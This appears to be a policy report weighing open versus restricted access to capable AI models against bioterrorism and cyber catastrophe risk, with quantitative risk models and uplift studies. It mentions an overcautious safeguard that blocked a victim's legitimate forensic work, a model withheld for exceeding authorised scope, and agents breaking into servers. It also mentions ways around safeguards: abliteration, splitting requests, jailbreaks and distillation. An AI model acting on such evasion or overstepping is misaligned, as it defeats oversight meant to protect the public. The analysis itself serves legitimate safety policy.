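# Broad or restricted access to capable AI models and the risk of engineered catastrophe

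## What is being decided, and the terms of the comparison

Access policy in artificial intelligence determines who may use a model once a developer has built it. Most models raise little difficulty. The hard cases are models that are good at biology or at breaking into computers, because people can use those skills to protect others or to harm them. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker fix it or help a criminal exploit it. A model that can troubleshoot virology experiments can speed up vaccine work, but it might also help someone start an epidemic. The developer has to decide who can use such a model before knowing what they will do with it.

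The outcome at issue is an engineered catastrophe, meaning mass death or a large-scale breakdown of vital systems that people cause deliberately with technology. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks would count, but a ransomware attack on one hospital would not. Some people think the way to avoid an engineered catastrophe is to reserve the most capable models for trusted institutions, such as a grid operator with permission to run a strong model against its own control software. "Trusted" here means only that a developer or a government has approved the organisation, whether or not it deserved approval.

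### Five levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways of sharing a model, ranging from no outside access to letting anyone download the model with its training data and code. The list sorts releases by what a user can do with the model. Who the user is matters just as much for the risk of catastrophe, so the five levels below separate the general public from people who have been vetted.

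| Access level | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Only what users choose to publish | Nothing after release | Nothing |
| Public hosted service | Requests and answers, within its data-retention terms | Single requests, whole topics, accounts | The model, at any time |
| Vetted access | The same, plus each user's identity and stated purpose | The same, though it chooses to block less | One user's approval, or the model |
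| Named partners only | The work of a short list of known organisations, as contracts allow | Whatever the agreements rule out | One partner's access, or the model |
| Internal use only | What its own staff do | Any use, through its own rules and controls | Access for any employee or team |

Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on private hardware and alter it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models have "no undo button". Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find someone who kept the file. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. Users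 can also remove built-in refusals through a process called abliteration, and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The safeguard most likely to survive release is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce some useful abilities.

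A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests. This lets the developer apply safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit harmful use. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2 has filters that stop requests for exploit code and for most biology research, and a weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The monitoring also looks for patterns across many requests, because a person can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces. According to CBS News, Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned them and reported them. If those users had been running a downloaded model, its developer would have had no way to notice.

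Contracts can still limit what the developer sees. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data for safety monitoring for 30 days by default, but eligible business customers can have terms under which it keeps none. For these customers, Anthropic is introducing automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems. Anthropic can switch off a hosted model (customers lost access to Fable 5 after its launch until Anthropic restored it), but it cannot retrieve exploit code the model has already written or answers a rival has used to train another model. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that this practice, illicit distillation, happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

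Under vetted access, users who prove their identity and their need for a capability get a version with fewer blocks. The developer has less control over each request but knows whom to hold responsible. A named-partner release narrows access to organisations chosen by the developer or a government. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to such organisations at the request of the US administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The most restrictive option is to keep the model inside the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, by its own account, the model was not good enough at staying within the scope its users had authorised.

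One model can be released at two of these levels at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable goes to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos goes to organisations that apply and pass a check. A developer that hosts its model can therefore decide which users get which capabilities. Publishing the weights removes that option because it releases all of the model's capabilities at once.

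### What widening access adds and subtracts

Suppose a developer considers moving a model one level wider. The change in the total risk of an engineered catastrophe is

$\Delta R = M - D + T$

where $M$ is the risk that outsiders add by misusing the model, $D$ is the risk that better-equipped defenders remove by preventing attacks, and $T$ is the change, up or down, in the risk that trusted institutions themselves pose. The three need a common unit, say percentage points of yearly probability.

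The first term, $M$, depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how much the model helps them. This help, called uplift, is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task over their chance with the tools they would otherwise use. In an invented example, if a hobbyist has a 2 per cent chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and a 5 per cent chance with the model, the uplift is three percentage points. If the hobbyist already has another model that gives the same 5 per cent chance, the new one adds no uplift.

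Marginal risk, the same subtraction applied to a whole release, is the risk the release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Publishing a second open-weight model as capable as one already online adds very little risk. Since Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, the marginal risk of opening any given model should shrink fairly quickly. They also point out that small increments accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 3 per cent over the level its predecessor left, each increase looks negligible, but the total risk grows by about 34 per cent, which a developer who considers only marginal risk will miss.

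How large $D$ can be depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending, for a given kind of attack and given resources. With browser flaws, the balance can favour the defender. OpenAI's researchers used its model GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Once a user installs the fix, no attacker can use the flaw against them. The same discovery in a hospital device that nobody updates would help only the attacker. The balance can also shift as both sides invest more. In some cases of a formal model by the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, extra resources favour attackers at first and defenders later. There is no reason to expect biology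 to follow the pattern of software, because nobody can protect a whole population overnight.

Restricting a model lowers $D$ as well as $M$, and it can do so while a defender is responding to an attack. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Those models' safeguards had no reliable way to distinguish a victim from an attacker. CBS News reported that they misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

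People most often leave out the third term, $T$. Restricted access puts the strongest capabilities in a few organisations, each with employees who might misuse them and systems that thieves might enter. Wider access can lower this risk by giving outsiders comparable tools to notice and resist abuse. Wider access can also raise the risk, because adding two hundred organisations to an approved list adds two hundred sets of employees and passwords. So $T$ can be positive or negative, even for a single step from one access level to the next.

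A developer can't simply estimate the terms and add them up, because the estimates are too uncertain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $M$ is between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points a year, $D$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and $T$ between −0.1 and +0.1. The change in total risk then lies anywhere from −0.45 to +0.5, so the developer does not know whether widening access raises or lowers the risk. Better measurement would narrow the ranges, but the result would still depend on what other people do afterwards, such as whether firms install the fixes or whether a competitor publishes an equally capable model next month.

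Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open-weight model. This is some evidence of safety, but it is weak because the models people have had until now were less capable than the ones under discussion. Özcan and colleagues warn against mistaking the absence of a catastrophe for evidence of safety, which seems slightly too strong.

Well-informed people therefore disagree about the terms. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, which amounts to claiming that $D$ is large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he did not accept that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, and neither claim is enough to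 determine the sum.

It is unknown whether broader access raises or lowers the risk overall. This is a good reason not to release open weights as a first step, since a developer can widen access later but can never recall weights. It is a weaker reason not to offer a hosted service, which the developer can close again. Waiting also carries a risk, because an attack could come before defenders have been given access.

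### How developers have decided so far

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing fears of misuse, and then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Meta tried a form of vetting in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, but somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which Bengio and colleagues note matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. This brought openly released models close to the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release and gave it to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI faced similar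 risks that month but chose identity checks instead, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

### Who can use the strongest models in December 2026

The short partner-only phase ended in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic had said that wider access to Mythos-class models would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As of early December 2026, paying customers can use guarded versions of the strongest closed models from all three large US developers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). One of the Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen,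 has a free tier, but free OpenAI accounts include neither of the new GPT models.

Versions with fewer safeguards remain restricted. Organisations can get Mythos 5.2 by passing Anthropic's checks for cybersecurity or life-sciences work. Claude Enterprise customers can also use it through a code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme. On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security work. CNA reported that the rest of the tier would get access within weeks.

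How much the public versions leave out is disputed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI first kept its best cyber model for vetted teams, then put comparable capabilities on public sale two weeks later. OpenAI's ratings partly support this, since they place GPT-6 Cyber and both GPT-6.2 models at "Critical", the top cybersecurity threshold in its risk framework. So does a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours and for about $50.

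But the Institute ran its test with the cyber safeguards off, on a network with no security staff watching it. For customers, OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that it admits the new models are less useful than the earlier GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). PYMNTS is therefore right about what the model can do, but too quick to assume that customers can get the same from it. How much less they can get depends on how strong the safeguards are, and in early tests both models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI says that it then adjusted what they refuse.

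None of the November models has open weights. That includes Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, a Chinese company that has published many of its earlier models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is one of the most capable models that anyone can download. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

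## Estimating how many people could carry out an attack

The risk that outsiders add by misusing a model starts with a head count. A popular hosted service might have 100 million users, while a vetting programme might admit 10,000. Suppose each user has the same small chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and users act independently. The chance that a particular user causes none is $1-p$. The chance that all $n$ users cause none is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

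$1-(1-p)^n$

If $p$ is 1 in 100 million, this comes to about 0.01 per cent a year for 10,000 users and about 63 per cent for 100 million. The difference comes only from the number of users, since $p$ is the same for both groups. When the result is small, it is roughly $n$ times $p$, so ten times as many users means about ten times the risk.

Neither assumption is quite right. Attackers imitate one another, so attempts may come in clusters with long gaps between them. If they do, a decade without an attempt is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if attempts were independent. Users also differ in their ability to carry out an attack. A programme that admits only biologists makes $n$ much smaller, but it may raise the average $p$, because biologists are better able than most people to make a virus.

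The value of $p$ will also differ between cybersecurity and biology. Many people are willing to break into computers because criminals do it for money every day, but few of them have any reason to bring down a national grid. Hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, and few of those who do would be able to. This makes $p$ tiny and very hard to measure in biology, and multiplying it by 100 million turns a small error into a large one.

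### Willing and able

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this worry in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many white balls, which are useful inventions, and some grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and enormous industrial plants, but nobody could have been sure of this before doing the physics. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He argues that some people would do it, because any large population contains a few who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Police could not watch everyone closely enough to stop them all, and civilisation would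 be unlikely to survive.

If a capable model made engineering a pandemic that easy, opening the model to the public would be disastrous even if nearly every user were decent. But this argument holds only if at least one person is both willing and able to carry out an attack.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how many people would be willing to spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. The estimate is 0.3 per million per year among people with a PhD in laboratory biology, 0.03 among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 among everyone else. Righetti thinks the true rate for the first two groups could be ten times higher or lower.

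This motive is rare, partly because most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb gets it with far less work. A contagious disease also kills the attacker's own side, which may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that are not contagious. Righetti points to doomsday cults and people who think humanity should die out as exceptions, and notes that someone acting alone has fewer allies to protect.

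His numbers come partly from comparisons with other rare violence, and one of these looks wrong. He suggests that people might attempt epidemic terrorism about as often as Americans try to assassinate their president, which he puts at 32 attempts per 400 million person-years. But the 32 plots he counts elsewhere cover the period since the Second World War, or roughly 20 billion person-years in the United States. Unless he has a narrower group in mind, this comparison gives a rate around fifty times too high. Such comparisons may also greatly underestimate the rate, because police do not publish every plot. Public records show about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, yet some of the specialists Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

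Righetti thinks about 220 million people worldwide could afford the equipment. If his rates hold for all of them, including those who would certainly fail, two or three people would try an attack each year. That seems high, because it implies about 80 attempts in thirty years, and a database he cites lists only 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Still, those cases are enough to support the part of Bostrom's assumption that some people are willing to try.

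Righetti estimates that, without AI, the chance that someone both willing and able carries out an attack is about 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.1 to 8 per cent. If everyone who tried could make and release a virus, and the rest of his model stayed the same, including his guess that one release in five would start an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 41 per cent a year. So Bostrom is right about what would happen if the work became easy. For now, the difficulty of the work protects people far more than the rarity of bad intentions does. The question for access policy is how much of that difficulty a model removes, and for whom.

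### Why the number of steps matters

An attack is a chain of steps, and failing at any one of them ends it. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use this to ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few organisations with many. They give each actor a level of power $x$, which can stand for skill, money and staff combined. The chance that an actor completes one step is

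$p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5\tanh(g(x - x_0))$

Here $p(x)$ is the chance that an actor with power $x$ completes a single step, which is different from the yearly chance $p$ above. Because tanh rises from −1 to 1, $p(x)$ follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) from nearly 0 for very weak actors to nearly 1 for very strong ones. An actor with power $x_0$ has a 50% chance of completing the step, and $g$ sets how steep the curve is around that point. If an attack takes $N$ independent steps of equal difficulty, the actor completes it with probability $p(x)^N$.

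Sandberg and Nelson also assume that power follows a power law. This means that the number of actors at power $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$ for some constant $a$, so that each doubling of power divides the number of actors by the same amount. Hobbyists are then very numerous, well-funded laboratories much less so, and governments fewer still. To see who is likely to be behind a successful attack, multiply the number of actors at each level by their chance of success:

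$x^{-a}\,p(x)^N$

The first factor is larger for weak actors because there are so many of them, but the second is larger for strong actors, by a ratio that grows with each added step. An actor with $x$ well below $x_0$ has a chance of roughly $e^{-2g(x_0-x)}$ of succeeding at each step, so the chance of completing all $N$ steps is about $e^{-2gN(x_0-x)}$. This chance shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, while the number of weak actors stays the same.

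Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance of completing any step of an attack, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. If an attack takes one step, about 3,000 weak actors and 9 strong ones succeed. Each further step triples a strong actor's chance of success relative to a weak actor's. Because there are a thousand times as many weak actors, they are the more likely source of a successful attack if it takes up to six steps, and strong actors are if it takes seven or more. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.06 among all the weak actors and 3.5 among the strong.

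*Who Should We Fear More* therefore concludes that the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. A model could reduce the number of steps by doing some of them itself, and it could also make every step easier. If it doubled the weak actors' chance of success at each of the ten steps, from 30 to 60 per cent, their expected successes would rise about a thousandfold, from 0.06 to 60. This is the strongest argument for taking large numbers of amateurs seriously, but it holds only if the model helps with every step.

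If a model helps with nine steps but not with a hard tenth, the gain is much smaller. With 10,000 weak actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of completing the tenth step, even perfect help with the other nine brings the expected number of successes to only 0.01. Sandberg and Nelson conclude more generally that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit for every actor. The effect of a model's help therefore depends heavily on whether such a step exists.

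Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the main obstacle is finding out whether a new agent will spread in the real world. Spread, he says, depends almost entirely on the hosts and their surroundings, so even a superintelligent AI could not predict it from the agent's genes alone. Tests on caged animals are a poor substitute for observing people going about their lives. Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only a well-funded programme designed to do harm could produce a catastrophic agent. He therefore recommends that governments look for such programmes and worry less about controlling access for large numbers of people.

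Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but the two papers are closer than he suggests. He takes them to have said that weak actors make up most of the danger, when they said nearly the opposite. His argument that spread is hard to predict is convincing, but the figure of up to tens of millions is only his judgement. A reckless attacker might also skip the testing and release a known virus in the hope that it spreads. Montague replies that known diseases are usually easier to get from nature than to engineer. He names smallpox as the main exception, and doctors already have vaccines for it and know what to do. This is a fair reply if the worry is a threat to civilisation, but it is much less reassuring about an epidemic that kills 100,000 people before anyone contains it.

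### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti tries to estimate the expected deaths per year from epidemics started by "lone wolves", which he defines as individuals or groups of up to five whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. By an epidemic he means an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough money, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police, the rate at which people try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. This is the head count from the start of the section, with $p$ divided into parts that people can debate separately.

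The table gives his central values for the first four quantities.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Of those, would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
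| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |

The other two estimates, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths per epidemic, are the same for everyone. Righetti puts the first at about 20 per cent. He builds this from a 40 per cent chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80 per cent chance that it then does, although these multiply to 16 per cent. He uses a figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based on natural epidemics.

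The "with AI" values are for a future system that would pass two tests. In a randomised trial, it would enable 10 more in every 100 science and engineering graduates to recreate an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It would also help such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that such a system would help PhDs as well, and that more people would try once success looked more likely.

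The three-month limit in the first test matters because few attackers would keep going for long. Righetti estimates that about 32 per cent of those who put in one month would last three months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years. But beginners need time to succeed. In a survey he draws on, the median respondent gave a graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months of work and 7 per cent after twelve. So most of the few beginners who would succeed today are unusually persistent. To add much to the total risk, a model would have to help less persistent people succeed before they give up.

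With all of this in place, Righetti estimates that the number of people who could make a virus and get past the obstacles would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without AI (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) and about 1 per cent with it (0.15 to about 13). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). If AI or some other tool could also help find new viruses able to cause an epidemic, he puts the chance at 1.3 per cent and expected deaths at 52,000. These figures all assume no further protections, such as stronger safeguards on the models.

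### Help for everyone or only for specialists

Righetti's figures allow a rough comparison of broad and restricted access, though he does not make one himself. Suppose that either everyone gets AI help or only the biology PhDs do. The second case is a crude stand-in for a vetting programme that admits only biologists.

The label on the third row of the table must be a mistake. In his summary, Righetti describes the row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that trained biologists get caught more often than amateurs. In the body of the report, he defines the same quantity as the operational success rate and multiplies by it to find how many people get through. The summary also gives 33 per cent for the two less skilled groups, while the detailed tables give 26 per cent.

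| Yearly chance of an epidemic started by | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| AI help for everyone | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |
| AI help only for PhDs | 0.24% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.28% |

These totals were calculated for this report by multiplying Righetti's central values for each group and adding the results. With 33 per cent instead of 26, they would be 0.17, 1.4 and 0.29 per cent.

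The products of Righetti's middle inputs differ slightly from the 0.15 and 1.05 per cent he publishes because he varies every input across its range, runs the model 100,000 times and reports the median. That median need not equal the product of the middle inputs. The difference is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.16 per cent by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 deaths a year, twice his figure, because the 2.5 million is an average raised by a few very large epidemics. This matters for decisions because expected deaths should be an average, and Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. If his results are roughly log-normal, as products of many uncertain numbers tend to be, the average chance of an epidemic is about 0.35 per cent without AI and 2.6 per cent with it, and average deaths are around four times his medians.

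On these numbers, helping everyone adds about 0.97 percentage points of yearly risk, and helping only the PhDs adds 0.12, about an eighth as much. Restricting access removes most of the added risk because it excludes so many people. Per person, however, helping a biologist adds about 25 times as much risk as helping a science or engineering graduate, because the biologist is both more likely to succeed and, Righetti believes, more likely to try. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. A vetting programme that checks only qualifications would admit the people who are individually most dangerous, though there are few enough of them that the total risk stays low.

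The comparison probably overstates the benefits of restriction. It assumes that nobody outside the approved group gets hold of the model or an equally good one, and it leaves out any defensive work the excluded people would have done. Nearly half of the extra risk from broad access also depends on a guess that people without a PhD would make twice as many attempts once AI made success more likely. Without that increase, helping everyone would add about 0.53 points instead of 0.97. Righetti's reason for the guess is sensible, since people are more inclined to try something that might work, but nobody has measured the effect. Even without the increase, broad access would add over four times as much risk as access for biologists alone.

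Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave their own values for each part of the model. Their combined median estimates imply a 0.1 per cent chance of an epidemic each year without AI and 0.6 per cent with it, a little below Righetti's. The similarity gives slightly more reason to trust his inputs, but the participants had first read a draft with his reasoning and numbers, so they may have stayed close to him unintentionally. They also disagreed so much with each other that for some values one person's whole range lay outside another's.

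### What a larger group of forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a separate, larger survey that did not show participants Righetti's estimates. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with virology experiments. The estimate rose by a similar amount for some other AI capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

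The survey's fivefold rise supports Righetti's sevenfold one less than it seems to, because he used answers from the same survey to help set several of his inputs, including how long attackers persist and how often beginners succeed. The two figures also measure different things, since the survey's epidemic is ten times larger than his and the person behind it need not be acting alone.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the expert median should now be 1.5 per cent rather than 0.3. Some of that increase seems warranted, but perhaps not all of it, because someone who expects no AI to pass a test until the 2030s probably imagines that an AI able to pass it will be powerful in many other ways. When a model passes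 much sooner, AI may have advanced faster than expected, or the test may have measured less than people thought.

In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent assuming that developers had to keep the weights of frontier models closed, that they safeguarded the models against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules), and that companies making synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

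The survey cannot show that closed weights prevent pandemics. It treated closed weights and jailbreak safeguards as a single measure, so nobody estimated the effect of closing the weights without the safeguards. The return almost to the baseline came from combining that measure with screening, and screening might account for most of the fall. Closed weights might also do little by themselves but make it possible for safeguards to last.

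The experts' forecasts bear on the choice between open weights and hosted models, but hardly at all on who should be allowed to use a hosted model. A model that anyone can use through a website still has closed weights, and if its safeguards work, it meets the condition the experts had in mind, so the forecasts do not favour vetted access over a public service.

### Why there have been so few attacks

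Anyone alarmed by these numbers has to explain why bioterrorism has killed so few people. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths worldwide between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters. No terrorist is known to have used a contagious virus successfully. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports that specialists with decades of laboratory experience said bioweapons are hard to make, and concludes that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed as one of the field's "myths" the idea that the growth of amateur biology would equip bioterrorists.

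The record shows that such attacks are rare, but it can't distinguish between the rates in dispute. If the chance of an epidemic had been 0.15 per cent every year for fifty years, the chance of seeing none would be about 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would still be about 61 per cent, so fifty years without an epidemic is likely at either rate. The record is evidence against a rate of 10 per cent, at which the chance of seeing none would be only 0.5 per cent. It also mostly predates capable models, so it provides little evidence about any increase those models cause.

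One can try to estimate the chance of a large attack from the small ones that have happened. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in past biological and chemical terrorism, attacks became about three times less likely with each tenfold rise in deaths. If there is one attack a year and the pattern continues to 100,000 deaths, the chance of an attack that large is about 0.3 per cent a year. This equals the median expert's baseline, though the match may well be coincidence. Nobody has observed an attack near that size, and a pattern that fits poisonings and anthrax letters may not fit a contagious disease.

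The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a stronger objection. Righetti cites estimates that the cult was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion in today's money and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If an organisation with that much money could not make a biological weapon, a graduate with a chatbot and a few thousand dollars seems unlikely to succeed.

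Aum Shinrikyo had money, but one plausible reason it failed with botulinum toxin is that it didn't know how to keep its equipment sterile. A good model might supply that knowledge, and biology has also become easier since the 1990s. But people can know that equipment has to be sterile and still do the work carelessly, however much advice they get, and a lone attacker has no colleagues to catch mistakes. Aum's failure is a good reason to doubt that a model which answers questions well will produce competent attackers, and a reason to test this with beginners in a laboratory. The case also bears on willingness, because some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought the cult might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to it.

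Other critics think lone attackers get too much attention compared with states. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attack that takes many steps is more likely to come from a powerful actor, which partly supports this view. But the relevant risk for access policy is marginal risk, the risk that wider access adds. A state with a weapons programme can hire scientists and obtain AI by other means, so opening a model to the public probably adds little to its capabilities but could help a beginner a lot. Righetti chose lone attackers partly for this reason, and says his result might be better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

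The more serious gap concerns groups that are neither lone attackers nor states. Aum, for example, had too many people working on weapons to count as a lone attacker in Righetti's model. Such groups are few, but their members can divide the work and keep at it for years, which most lone attackers would not do. They may also need help with fewer steps than a beginner does, so an AI model too weak to guide a beginner through the whole process might still be enough for them.

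## Measuring what a model adds to an attacker's ability

Righetti's higher estimate of epidemic risk assumes a future AI system that would enable 10 more graduates in every 100 to make a virus in a laboratory. To find out how close real models come, researchers have to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Measuring it properly requires comparing two groups of people, one with the model and one with only the tools they would otherwise use. Few tests do this, and most examine the model by itself, which is cheaper and much faster.

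| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | How many expert-level questions a model answers correctly | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Planning exercise | How good a plan people write with and without the model | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Randomised laboratory trial | How often people complete real tasks with and without the model | Other kinds of user, other tasks and newer models |
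| Simulated network | How far a model gets in attacking practice computers | Defenders who respond, and how far people would get without the model |
| Records of misuse | What people tried to do with a hosted model | Attempts that nobody detected, and what the same people could have done without the model |

### Benchmarks and plans in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. Experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

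Those scores are for models working alone. Beginners who took the test with a model's help averaged 28 per cent, which is better than the experts but only about half of what the latest models scored alone. The beginners may have had older models, which would explain some of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that they asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which beginners did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Because the study had a control group, it measures uplift, but only for work that people can do on a screen.

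In a planning exercise, people write out how they would carry out an attack, and specialists grade the result. OpenAI ran one in 2024 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found a clear gain for PhD biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The 2024 results are weak evidence that experts gain more than beginners, perhaps because they know what to ask. The grades are only opinions, since nobody can check them by carrying out the plans.

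A chatbot's score may also understate what it can do with other software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its issue brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that testing models and specialised biology programs separately can miss what they can do together. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models on choosing and running such programs. Many scored about 80 per cent when asked which program performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most could run the programs, but not reliably.

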